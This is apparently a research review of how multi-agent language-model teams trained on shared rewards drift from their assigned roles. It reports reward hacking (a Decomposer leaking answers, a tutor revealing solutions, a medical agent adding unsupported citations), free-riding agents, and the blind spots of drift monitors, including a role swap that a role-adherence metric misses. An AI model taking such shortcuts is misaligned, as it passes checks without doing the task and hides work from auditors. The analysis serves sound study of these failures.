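Another probe supports this suspicion. When Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with an unrelated one, the Reader trained on the terminal reward alone still answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. A Reader trained with their remedy scored 3.0%, because it mostly declined to answer. But the model had scored 20.5% before any training. The drifted Reader could therefore answer some questions from memory, but the probe does not show that reinforcement learning taught it to.

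The Decomposer's shortcut was to read the answers in the passages and pass them to the Solver, rather than recall them from memory. When the researchers removed the passages, its team's accuracy fell to 0.05.

The sudden change in the Decomposer resembles a pattern in the puzzle world. Of 210 reinforcement learning runs there, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so it can reinforce an action only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds. Before training, the Decomposer was already inserting answers into about one sub-question in seven, so there was existing behaviour to reinforce. If it had done this much less often, it might never have learned the shortcut from the same training.

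### How Role Anchor works

Cao and colleagues propose a remedy, Role Anchor, which adds the role to the training objective by measuring how much the role prompt changes what a model writes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Cao and colleagues calculate these probabilities under two prompts. The role prompt s_r contains the full instructions, while the neutral prompt s₀ leaves out the ones that matter for the role. If h is the text so far and v is a possible next token, the role utility is

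u(h, v) = log p(v | h, s_r) − log p(v | h, s₀)

A positive value means the role prompt makes the token more likely. Rearranging the formula gives p(v | h, s_r) = p(v | h, s₀) · e^u(h, v), so the role prompt multiplies each token's default probability by e^u(h, v).

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, only the relative sizes of these factors affect behaviour, and adding the same constant to every token's utility changes nothing. Role Anchor therefore centres the utilities of the model's five most likely tokens at each position by subtracting their average from each one. The penalty L is the average squared difference between these centred values and those that a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning, gives for the same tokens. Training maximises the expected terminal reward minus λ times the sum of the agents' penalties, where λ sets the strength of the anchor.

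Suppose the Decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue only with "#1" or "Nepal". Before training, the role prompt makes the odds of "#1" four times as high as under the neutral prompt. The table shows three ways training could change the model.

| Decomposer | Probability of "#1", neutral prompt | Probability of "#1", role prompt | Centred utility of "#1" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
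| Before training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Leaks less by default | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0 |
| No longer responds to the role prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Leaks more by default | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0 |

The second row shows why centring is necessary. The role prompt still multiplies the odds by four, but the uncentred utilities of both tokens have fallen by 0.31. Without centring, the penalty would be about 0.09, which would discourage an improvement during training. In the third row, the role prompt no longer makes any difference, which increases the penalty.

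The Decomposer in the last row writes "Nepal" 83 per cent of the time, yet its penalty is zero because the role prompt still has the same effect on the odds as before. Role Anchor preserves a prompt's effect but doesn't ensure good behaviour, so a low penalty can't replace the probes. In the experiments, the probe results stayed near their starting values, with an insertion rate of about 0.14 and an evidence-following accuracy of about 0.87.

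Role Anchor also relies on the role prompt having worked before training. Cao and colleagues checked this with the original models and found modest effects. The role prompt lowered the Decomposer's insertion rate from 0.21 to 0.13 and raised the Reader's evidence-following accuracy from 0.580 to 0.659. The Decomposer's neutral prompt still includes instructions to decompose questions and refer to earlier answers by number. It mainly lacks a worked example and the explicit ban on writing answers, so the anchor in this team preserves the effect of that ban more than the effect of the role as a whole.

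The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and trainable weights, so it cannot be used with models available only through a company's interface. It added about a fifth to the training time.

### Did most of the gain depend on leaking?

In the paper's table of final results, the anchor reduced the first team's accuracy from 0.447 to 0.380, a difference of about 12 of the 176 test questions, and the second team's from 0.550 to 0.297. It is uncertain whether the anchor really lowers the Reader's team's accuracy, because in the comparison of penalty strengths, a weak anchor raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41 and evidence-following accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90.

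The loss was far larger for the Decomposer's team, whose accuracy rose by 0.310 when it was trained on the terminal reward alone but by only 0.057 when it was trained with the anchor. Cao and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 points across three seeds. Dividing the two average gains gives a loss of 82 per cent. The paper's figure can differ because calculating the percentage loss for each run and then averaging need not give the same result. They conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

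This conclusion holds only if the anchor blocks leaks without discouraging legitimate learning. But it penalises any change in the role prompt's relative effect, including useful ones. It would penalise a Decomposer for learning to obey the ban more strictly. It would also penalise one for learning to word its sub-questions more simply for a weak Solver, if that changed how the role prompt affected its choice of words. Some of the missing 86 per cent could be learning of this kind.

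Cao and colleagues measured how closely each weight update (the change that training makes to a model's parameters) pointed in the same direction as the previous one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For the Decomposer without the anchor, this similarity rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 at about the time the leaks surged. With the anchor, the Decomposer's average similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.07, while the Reader's fell only from 0.32 to 0.20. The researchers take the Reader's smaller drop as a sign that it still had something legitimate to learn.

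The "drift direction" is the average update of the unanchored model during the period of strongest drift. The unanchored Decomposer's updates had an alignment of +0.50 with this direction, compared with −0.06 for the anchored Decomposer. For the Reader, the values were +0.22 unanchored and +0.006 anchored.

These results show that the anchored models changed in a different way, but not what the anchor blocked. The drift direction contains everything the unanchored model was learning at the time, whether leaking or legitimate skill. The unanchored updates are bound to align with it to some extent, since it is their average. A value near zero is also not very informative, because two unrelated directions among millions of parameters are almost always close to perpendicular. The low similarity between the anchored Decomposer's successive updates could mean that it had little left to learn without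 leaking, or that the penalty stopped it from learning anything consistently.

As the penalty strength λ increased, the Decomposer's insertion rate fell almost steadily, but accuracy dropped at intermediate strengths and then recovered to 0.35 at the highest. If the lost accuracy had come only from leaking, accuracy should not have recovered while leaks were still falling. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty forces the Decomposer to find a legitimate strategy that it does not fully adopt at intermediate strengths. If so, the Decomposer misses some legitimate learning there, and the size of the accuracy loss depends partly on λ.

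Penalising the leaks themselves would be a more direct test, and Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) ran one on a similar team in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They trained a tutor model to help a student model with mathematics. When they rewarded the tutor only for the student's success, it gave away the solution in 89.5 per cent of conversations, up from 29.3 per cent before training. Conversations with the tutor had raised the student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points before training, and raised it by 36.2 points afterwards. The researchers then subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever judge models rejected the tutoring, either for revealing the answer or for being unhelpful. Leaks fell to 25.1 per cent of conversations, but the student's success rate still improved by 30.9 points.

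With leaks held slightly below their original level, the tutor kept about 79 per cent of its training gain, compared with 14 per cent for the Decomposer. This doesn't refute Cao and colleagues, because the student had 8 billion parameters and could use a hint, while a 0.5-billion-parameter Solver might have been unable to benefit from even a perfect decomposition. But the penalties differed too, and without a direct leak penalty on the Decomposer, we can't tell how much of its lost gain was due to the weak Solver and how much to the anchor.

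All the main results come from three seeds, models of at most 7 billion parameters, and test sets of 176 and 200 questions. The surviving gain of 0.057 equals about 11 more correct answers out of 200. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. Yang and colleagues cite role drift during training as a known phenomenon, but they studied prompted teams and did not reproduce it.

### Other teams trained on a shared reward

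Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained a generator to solve problems and an evaluator to accept each attempt or send it back. Both received the same reward for a correct final answer. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and a separate policy for each role, accuracy in mathematics rose from 28.7 to 57.6 per cent.

The evaluator, however, learned to check whether an attempt was finished rather than whether it was correct. After training, it accepted only 73 of 756 wrong attempts that had run out of space before reaching an answer, but it rejected only 2 of 99 wrong attempts that were complete. A fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt did about as well with the two larger model sizes. With the smallest, the evaluator's comments often contained the answer, so it had taken over some of the generator's work, much as the Decomposer had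 taken over the Solver's. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so these patterns may vary between runs.

Even a single agent can stop using retrieval for its intended purpose. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent that searches for evidence, answers a question and cites its sources. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that did not support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. The agent had learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards. This independently supports the Reader result with a different probe and a harder task, though it involves no division of labour between agents.

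An agent can also abandon its role without raising the team's score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, lists free-riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed it in a team in which one agent plans and monitors and another does the detailed reasoning. During training, the reasoning agent began sending blank messages or copying the planner, and its measured influence on the next step approached zero. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

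Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the training algorithm, which divides each conversation's contribution to learning by its number of turns. If two conversations earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the first has a weight of one half and each turn of the second a weight of one quarter. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training is biased towards them. Removing this division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When an agent abandons its role, the training algorithm may therefore be a cause as well as the reward.

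Joint training can also make agents more distinct. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a planning agent and a tool-using agent trained together reached a success rate of 96.0 per cent on a route-planning task, and swapping their trained policies reduced it to 6.0 per cent. The drop shows that the agents had learned different jobs, but not that these were the jobs in their prompts. A Decomposer that leaks answers and a Solver that copies them would probably also score much lower after a swap.

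### Other ways to protect a role

Role Anchor is useful when a designer can describe a role in a prompt but can't easily score it. If the forbidden or required behaviour is easy to check, penalising or rewarding it directly may work better. Chen and colleagues gave their medical agent credit for a correct answer only if its cited sources supported every claim, with smaller rewards for relevant searches and a penalty for searching too much. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7 per cent, and accuracy was 75.1 per cent, about the same as without the condition. But the condition only checks whether the sources support the claims, so an agent could pass by answering from memory and then finding sources that support the answer.

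Another option is to reward an agent for influencing its teammates. Zhang and colleagues combined such a reward with a corrected algorithm and a way for the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and restart. Average accuracy across seven mathematics tests rose from 52.0 to 58.4 per cent with 7-billion-parameter models. But influence alone would be the wrong target for the Decomposer, because an agent that writes the answer into a sub-question strongly influences the Solver.

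*MAS-OPD* (2026) instead trains the division of roles by distillation, in which agents learn from a teacher model. When the agents' outputs conflict, only the teacher is told which agent caused the conflict. This provides information about individual agents that a terminal reward lacks, but the roles will be only as good as the teacher's guidance.

Separate rewards can also create shortcuts. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a risk in training a generator alongside a verifier that earns reward for judging solutions accurately. If training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the generator may produce empty answers because the verifier can easily recognise them as wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines a single model that generates answers and also scores them. Its reward can rise because the answers improve or because the scoring becomes more lenient. In a simple version of this training, the model's score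 on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

### Is this objective drift?

The Reader and the Decomposer both show role drift, but neither abandoned the specified objective of producing a correct final answer. Whether they also show objective drift depends on what else the designer wanted.

For the Reader, the missing requirement was groundedness, that is, its answers should depend on the retrieved evidence. This matters when facts change, and the probe with altered passages roughly indicates what would happen then. In the table of final results, the Reader trained on the terminal reward alone scored 0.589 on this probe, and the anchored Reader scored 0.869. If the designer wanted a system that follows an updated collection of documents, the Reader's reliance on memory is objective drift.

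A designer might instead want answers that are true even when the search program makes a mistake. Mount Diablo is not in Nevada, so for this designer a Reader that ignores the altered passage is useful. Cao and colleagues accept that the choice of which source to trust depends on how the system will be used. The Reader's prompt favoured the passages, but the reward did not enforce that choice.

The Decomposer still took its answers from the passages, so updated documents would continue to affect what the team says. But the team became harder to audit, because a person who reads the sub-questions can no longer see the Solver work out each step. Cao and colleagues also mention the loss of parallel work, but in their experiment a single Solver answered the sub-questions in order, so they did not measure any loss of speed.

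If the designer needed groundedness or auditability, the agents' new behaviour is drift that began with a misspecified reward, and training the team for longer on that reward would not correct it. If the designer needed only correct answers, the leaking Decomposer has found a useful emergent role, and the designer still has to decide whether the Solver is worth running.

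## How can complementary roles be told from random differences?

Cao and colleagues could check the Reader and the Decomposer against their prompts, because each prompt described a job. Where nobody has written down the roles, the differences between agents may be accidental. A language model picks its words partly at random, so ten copies of one model with the same prompt can soon behave differently. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a way to test whether such differences complement each other. The test compares a team's record with null models, which here are shuffled copies of the record that no longer contain the coordination being tested for.

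### A game that needs different guesses

In a game Riedl took from research on human groups, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. After every round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how large the group is. Human groups can solve the game reliably by developing specialised roles.

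Suppose ten agents must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, it is 140, which is too high. If they keep reacting alike, they can alternate between these totals for ever without reaching 137, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten. The team wins if seven agents guess 14 and three guess 13. It doesn't matter which three, so the division of labour is useful even if chance decides who does what.

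Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, all the agents received the same instructions, which told them to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, Riedl kept the personas and also told each agent to consider what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl therefore asked for complementary roles in this condition but did not specify which agents would guess high and which low.

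### Synergy and redundancy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that a team's members carry about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one member, and redundant information is available from each of several members. Synergistic information is available only from several members considered together.

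Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and their total is right only if one guesses high and the other low. One guess alone gives no information about whether the total is right, but the two together determine it, which is pure synergy. If the agents instead always make the same guess, either guess gives as much information as both, which is pure redundancy. Agents that respond to the same goal will carry some of the same information about it, and Riedl treats this redundancy as a sign of alignment.

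A score called the practical criterion measures whether the team as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately. Let X_{k,t} be agent k's guess in round t minus an equal share of the target. The sum of these deviations, V_t, is the team's error. The score is

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

where I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. S is positive if the team's current error tells us more about its next error than the members' separate contributions add up to.

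The sum counts shared information once for every agent that carries it. Suppose ten identical agents alternate between too high and too low, and we record each quantity only as high or low, as Riedl did in the main analysis. The team's error predicts the next error perfectly, which gives 1 bit, but each agent's own guess also gives 1 bit, so S = 1 − 10 = −9. Redundancy can therefore make the score negative even when there is synergy. A positive score shows that the team's error is predictable, but not that it is shrinking.

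Riedl calculates two other measures for every pair or triplet of agents in a group and takes the median. Emergence capacity is the part of a pair's joint next move that we can predict only from both agents' current guesses together. The measure I₃ is the information that three agents' current guesses together carry about the team's next error.

### Two ways to shuffle a record

Estimates of information tend to be too high when records are short, so a positive value means little by itself. Riedl recalculated each measure on shuffled copies of a group's record, usually 200. The p-value is essentially the share of copies that score at least as high as the real record. A low p-value means the shuffle destroyed some structure the score depends on, so different shuffles can be used to test for different kinds of structure.

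One shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, which keeps the round's total the same but removes each agent's habits. The other shuffle disrupts how the agents' guesses line up in time. The table applies both to two hypothetical teams of two agents that keep playing after hitting the target.

| Team | A's deviations | B's deviations | After an identity shuffle | After moving B's record by one round |
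|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | +3, +3, +3, +3 | −3, −3, −3, −3 | Totals stay at 0, but neither agent has a steady level | Nothing changes |
| Taking turns | +3, −3, +3, −3 | −3, +3, −3, +3 | Totals stay at 0, but the regular alternation disappears | Totals swing between +6 and −6 |

Both teams hit the target in every round. In the first team, the same agent always guesses high, while in the second, different agents guess high in different rounds. The agents' guesses are equally far apart in both teams in every round, so a diversity score that averaged this distance over rounds could not tell the teams apart.

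Riedl describes the time shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents, as moving B's record does in the table. According to an appendix, it cuts the record into short blocks of rounds and reorders them for all agents at once. The second version keeps each round's guesses together, so the turn-taking team's totals would stay at zero. It can test whether earlier rounds predict later ones, but not whether agents offset each other within a round. The main results use shuffled blocks, so they are better evidence of structure over time than of complementary guesses within a round.

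### Which differences last?

To find agents with lasting habits, Riedl fitted three nested models to each group's deviations. If y is one agent's deviation in round t and ε is leftover noise, we can write them as

m₀: y = β₀ + u_round + ε

m₁: y = β₀ + u_round + u_agent + ε

m₂: y = β₀ + u_round + u_agent + s_agent · t + ε

The model m₀ describes all agents identically and includes only fluctuations that the whole group shares. In m₁, each agent has its own level, so one may habitually guess higher than the rest. In m₂, each agent's contribution can also rise or fall at its own rate. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the terms added at each step improve the fit by more than chance would. A group counts as differentiated if the step from m₀ to m₁ or from m₁ to m₂ is significant at the 5 per cent level. Because there are two tests, at most about 10 per cent of groups without real differences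 should be counted as differentiated by chance.

Differentiation was more common in GPT-4.1 groups with personas than in those without, and most common in the theory-of-mind condition. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Each cell gives the share of groups that found the target, then the share that counted as differentiated.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
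|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 86% | 14% / 92% | 5.5% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 68% | 59% / 77% | 61% / 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 64% | 75% / 77% | 71% / 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51% / 89% | 71% / 94% | 58% / 97% |

Significant differences between agents were common even in the plain condition, where every agent had the same prompt. Riedl attributes these differences to noise and transient drift in the models' random responses, where "drift" means random wandering and not a change of objective. Noise can pass a test for lasting differences, probably because each agent's prompt lists its own earlier guesses. An agent that happens to start a little higher than the others will search from a different place, so one chance difference can affect many rounds. Stability within one run is therefore weak evidence that a role has a purpose.

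The smallest model is a clearer example. Between 80 and 92 per cent of its groups were differentiated, yet most of them never found the target and kept swinging between too high and too low. The differences between their agents did not cancel out the error.

Personas appear to make differences between agents steadier, but the particular personas seem to matter little. Riedl drew ten personas for each group from a list of twenty and found no sign that particular ones affected success (p = 0.239). Groups with more varied personas did no better than groups with similar ones (p = 0.403). A persona such as "quantum engineer" has no special use in this game, but it seems to give an agent an identity to stay consistent with.

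### What thinking about others added

The sign of alignment was clearest in the theory-of-mind condition, which asked agents to think about the others. After correction for chance and time trends, I₃ was clearly positive in that condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and around zero in the plain (p = 0.974) and persona (p = 0.846) conditions. Riedl concludes that personas alone give agents stable identities, and that adding reasoning about others also aligns the agents with the shared target. Triplets of agents provided hardly more information than the best pair within them, so the alignment seems to come from agents responding to the same feedback rather than from elaborate three-way coordination.

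The measurement alone does not establish this interpretation. I₃ shows that the agents' guesses predict the team's next error, which depends partly on the hidden target. But a team that swings regularly between too high and too low would also have a predictable error. If the theory-of-mind groups had become better at reaching the target, we would expect them to succeed more often, but the overall success rates of the three GPT-4.1 conditions did not differ significantly.

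The evidence for synergy also depends on pooling results across groups. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of individual GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent we would expect from chance alone. Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, and obtained a value below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results can hold because hundreds of moderately low p-values can add up to an extreme result. The pooled test supports a general claim about groups of this kind, but it can't establish that any particular group has complementary roles, which is what someone judging one deployed team needs to know.

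A second choice affects the conclusion even more. Before measuring synergy, Riedl removed behaviour that needs no coordination, and did so in two ways. One removed each agent's linear trend over time. The other subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that search by halving the range and ignore everyone else. When the analysis sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the emergence-capacity test gave these p-values:

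| Behaviour removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.0000032 | 0.991 |
| Independent halving search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two null models lead to opposite conclusions. Riedl considers the simulated searchers the stricter comparison, since they capture what agents would do on this task without coordinating, and attributes the p-value of 0.991 to sparse data. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the second row. However, its p-value of 0.025 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions, and a reader who preferred the first row would conclude that the theory-of-mind groups had no synergy.

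### Do complementary roles help the team succeed?

Riedl used a regression to relate the success of the GPT-4.1 groups to their synergy and redundancy. Neither predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy strengthened the association between synergy and the odds of success by about 27 per cent. Riedl and Rosas take this to mean that a team needs both complementary contributions and agreement on the goal.

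The relationship is hard to measure because groups that struggle play more rounds and have longer to develop coordination, which could make synergy appear to cause failure. Riedl therefore measured both quantities over the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups had already finished by then, so the analysis gave extra weight to the remaining groups that most resembled them in difficulty. These precautions are sensible, but the study did not assign groups different levels of synergy, so some other property of a group could still explain both its synergy and its success.

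Because the conditions were assigned at random, a more direct test is possible using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on success through synergy was 0.034 (interval roughly 0 to 0.07, p = 0.053). Riedl calls this marginal in the main text and significant in an appendix. "Marginal" is the better description, especially as the prompt did not significantly change success overall.

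All of this comes from one game, which suits the method unusually well because the guesses are numbers with an obvious total and the experimenter knows the target. The mathematics team of planner, solver and reviewer exchanges text. To apply the practical criterion to it, we would have to choose a quantity to record for each agent, an outcome to predict and an interval between the two. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine these choices, or which of several competing formulas for redundancy to use. They also note that redundant information is robust because several members carry it, while synergy is fragile because one member's failure can destroy it. In a redundant team, then, one agent could drift from the goal with little effect on the outcome.

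### Do role labels create roles?

A job title doesn't necessarily make an agent better at the job, even though an irrelevant biography can make it distinct. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that learn to make predictions from a dataset. They varied whether the prompt gave it a job title (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer), an expert's written procedure, or access to a tool that describes the data. The table shows F1 scores for three of the five datasets. F1 combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

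| Help given to the agent | WiFi | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Procedure, no title | 67.0 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and title | 64.3–67.0 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no title | 62.0 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and title | 62.0–78.6 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

A title alone changed almost nothing, while the procedure raised all three scores whether or not the agent had a title. On a fourth dataset, the procedure raised the score only from 35.0 to 36.8. With the data tool, scores on WiFi ranged from 62.0 to 78.6 depending on the title, but Orogat and colleagues ran each setting once, so that spread may be due to chance. Their result is good evidence that a title adds no skill for this model and these tasks. But they tested one agent at a time, so we still don't know whether titles help a team's members avoid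 interfering with one another's work.

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) compares three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, prompted to be a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy answered 100 school mathematics questions, and an embedding model turned its written reasoning into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the content. The average cosine similarity between agents was 0.888, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The paper concludes that role prompts change the phrasing but barely change the reasoning.

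That conclusion is plausible but hard to draw from the similarity alone, because three solutions to the same problem share its topic and numbers, whoever wrote them. The effective rank, another statistic from the same experiment, estimates how many independent directions the three lists cover. Its value of 2.17 out of a possible 3 suggests much less of a collapse. The paper also stresses that the choice of embedding affects the result. A verifier should be judged by whether it catches the solver's mistakes, which it could do in a text that closely resembles the solver's.

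### Teams that divide the work without labels

In some teams, agents come to behave differently from one another even though nobody assigns them roles. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven language models into a group chat about a fictional project, usually a food delivery app. The prompt gave each agent only a neutral name and a list of the others. Two judge models labelled nearly 14,000 messages from 208 runs for behaviours such as assigning a task to another agent, agreeing with someone by name or naming specific technologies. The labels were used to build a behavioural profile of each agent.

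The average similarity between profiles was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model. (These figures compare counts of five behaviours, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.888 for embedded text.) Replacing the neutral names with the models' real names raised the similarity in mixed groups to 0.77, and an empty prompt raised it to 0.89. Different models therefore behaved fairly similarly unless the prompt gave them some social context.

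El Kandoussi argues that the profiles emerge from interaction, because agents working alone showed any of the five behaviours in only 4.2 per cent of messages, compared with 64.3 per cent in groups. Part of this contrast follows from how the behaviours are defined, since an agent with no companions can't assign a task to one or agree with one by name. The drop in messages that name specific technologies, from 39 per cent in groups to 4 per cent alone, is more informative, because an agent can name technologies without companions.

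The behaviour closest to a useful role appeared when an agent failed. Each mixed group included a model that its provider had withdrawn and that returned only error notices. In 21 baseline runs, the judges found 13 responses to the failure, of which eight only noted the absence, two took over work and three redistributed it. This hints at complementary behaviour, but it was rare. El Kandoussi did not measure the quality of the plans, so the study can't show whether the differences between agents helped.

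*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) scored the quality of work from teams organised in different ways. In coordinated teams, one agent assigned roles and the others worked in parallel. In Sequential teams, agents acted in a fixed order, saw the finished work of those before them and chose their own roles. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, Sequential teams scored 0.875 and coordinated teams 0.767, a difference of 14 per cent. In a smaller trial with another model, Sequential teams beat fully autonomous teams by 44 per cent. The autonomous agents all chose roles at the same time, without seeing one another's current work, and often chose the same ones.

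The 14 per cent difference cannot be credited to free choice of roles alone, because the Sequential agents also had more information. When free and fixed roles were compared in groups of eight, the effects were smaller and mixed. Free roles raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.5 per cent and lowered that of GLM-5 by 9.6 per cent. Language models did all the scoring, and the tasks were synthetic. Dochkina's results are therefore better evidence for showing agents what their teammates have done than for abolishing assigned roles.

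The roles in these teams did not last. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names across tasks, and an index of role stability was near zero. Many of those names may describe similar work, but an agent's role on one task barely predicted its role on the next. When Dochkina gave agents skill profiles that built up over time, the index was 0.750 in groups of four and 0.906 in groups of 64. Whether a team develops lasting specialists may therefore depend on whether its agents carry anything over from earlier tasks.

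In *OpenLife* (2026), agents ran for long periods and kept a public presence. The content of their self-directed output diverged over time, which the paper attributes to their different concerns and behaviour rather than to stable personalities. One agent received the most messages, another contacted others the most, and a third stayed on the margins. These positions also need to be compared with a null model, because some agent will usually receive the most messages even if all of them choose whom to address at random.

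A good division of labour also doesn't require lasting roles. The Sequential teams scored well although their agents changed roles with almost every task. A monitor that flagged agents for changing roles between tasks would flag nearly all of these agents.

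## What can a behavioural baseline detect?

A behavioural baseline is a record of how an agent or team behaved during a reference period. A monitor compares later behaviour with this record. To build a baseline, a designer chooses the reference period, the features to record, and a distance measure that expresses the difference between two records as a number. The designer also sets an alarm threshold and a window, the stretch of recent behaviour that the monitor examines.

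Suppose the reviewer in the mathematics team sends back 20 per cent of answers in the reference period. The monitor checks windows of 50 answers and raises an alarm if the share differs from 20 per cent by more than ten percentage points. If nothing has changed, chance will still trigger an alarm in about one window in twenty. Requiring alarms in three consecutive, non-overlapping windows cuts that probability to about 1 in 8,000, but the monitor then needs 150 answers before it can report a real change.

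An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but not why. The reviewer may send back more answers because the problems have become harder. A steady rate can also mislead. If the designer installs a weaker solver, a good reviewer should send back more answers, so one that still sends back 20 per cent is probably letting mistakes through.

### An index based on past behaviour

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which reduces a team's behaviour to a single number. It combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. The measures fall into four groups of three, and the index is a weighted combination of the group averages.

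| Group | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of use, settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed per handover, role adherence |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of responses, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

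The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The weights limit what can trigger this alarm. Role adherence has a weight of one third of 0.25, or about 0.083, so if it fell to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.917. Even if all three coordination measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. A designer who cares about roles should look at role adherence separately.

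The short reference period is another weakness. A team that starts badly and then improves moves away from its baseline, so its score can fall. A team can also keep a high score with the wrong division of labour if it starts that way and never changes.

Rath's evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows. By 500 interactions, 53.2 per cent of financial analysis teams had drifted, compared with 31.8 per cent of teams automating office work. These percentages depend on how the simulation models agents, so they do not measure how often real teams drift.

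The simulated drift began after a median of 73 interactions, but here Rath counts drift from the point where the index falls below 0.85, not 0.75. The figure therefore does not show how soon the alarm would sound. To estimate the harm, Rath compares teams below 0.70 with teams above 0.85. The low-scoring teams completed 50.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for the high-scoring teams, and needed about three times as many human interventions. The comparison of interventions is partly circular because the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures in the index.

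The same problem affects one of the proposed remedies, which adds examples from the baseline period to the agents' prompts. After 200 interactions, the index was 0.86 for simulated teams with this remedy and 0.67 for those without it. But the remedy encourages agents to copy the baseline behaviour that the index compares them with, so a higher index need not mean better work.

### How the index misses a role swap

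Rath measures role adherence as the mutual information between the identity of an agent and the type of task it handles:

I(A; T) = Σ p(a, t) log₂ [p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t))]

Here p(a, t) is the share of all tasks that are of type t and go to agent a. Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, share planning and checking tasks, which are equally common. Ada is assigned to plan and Ben to check.

| Division of work | Ada plans | Ada checks | Ben plans | Ben checks | Mutual information |
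|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assigned | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Each does a quarter of the other's job | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.19 bits |
| Both do everything equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| Complete swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

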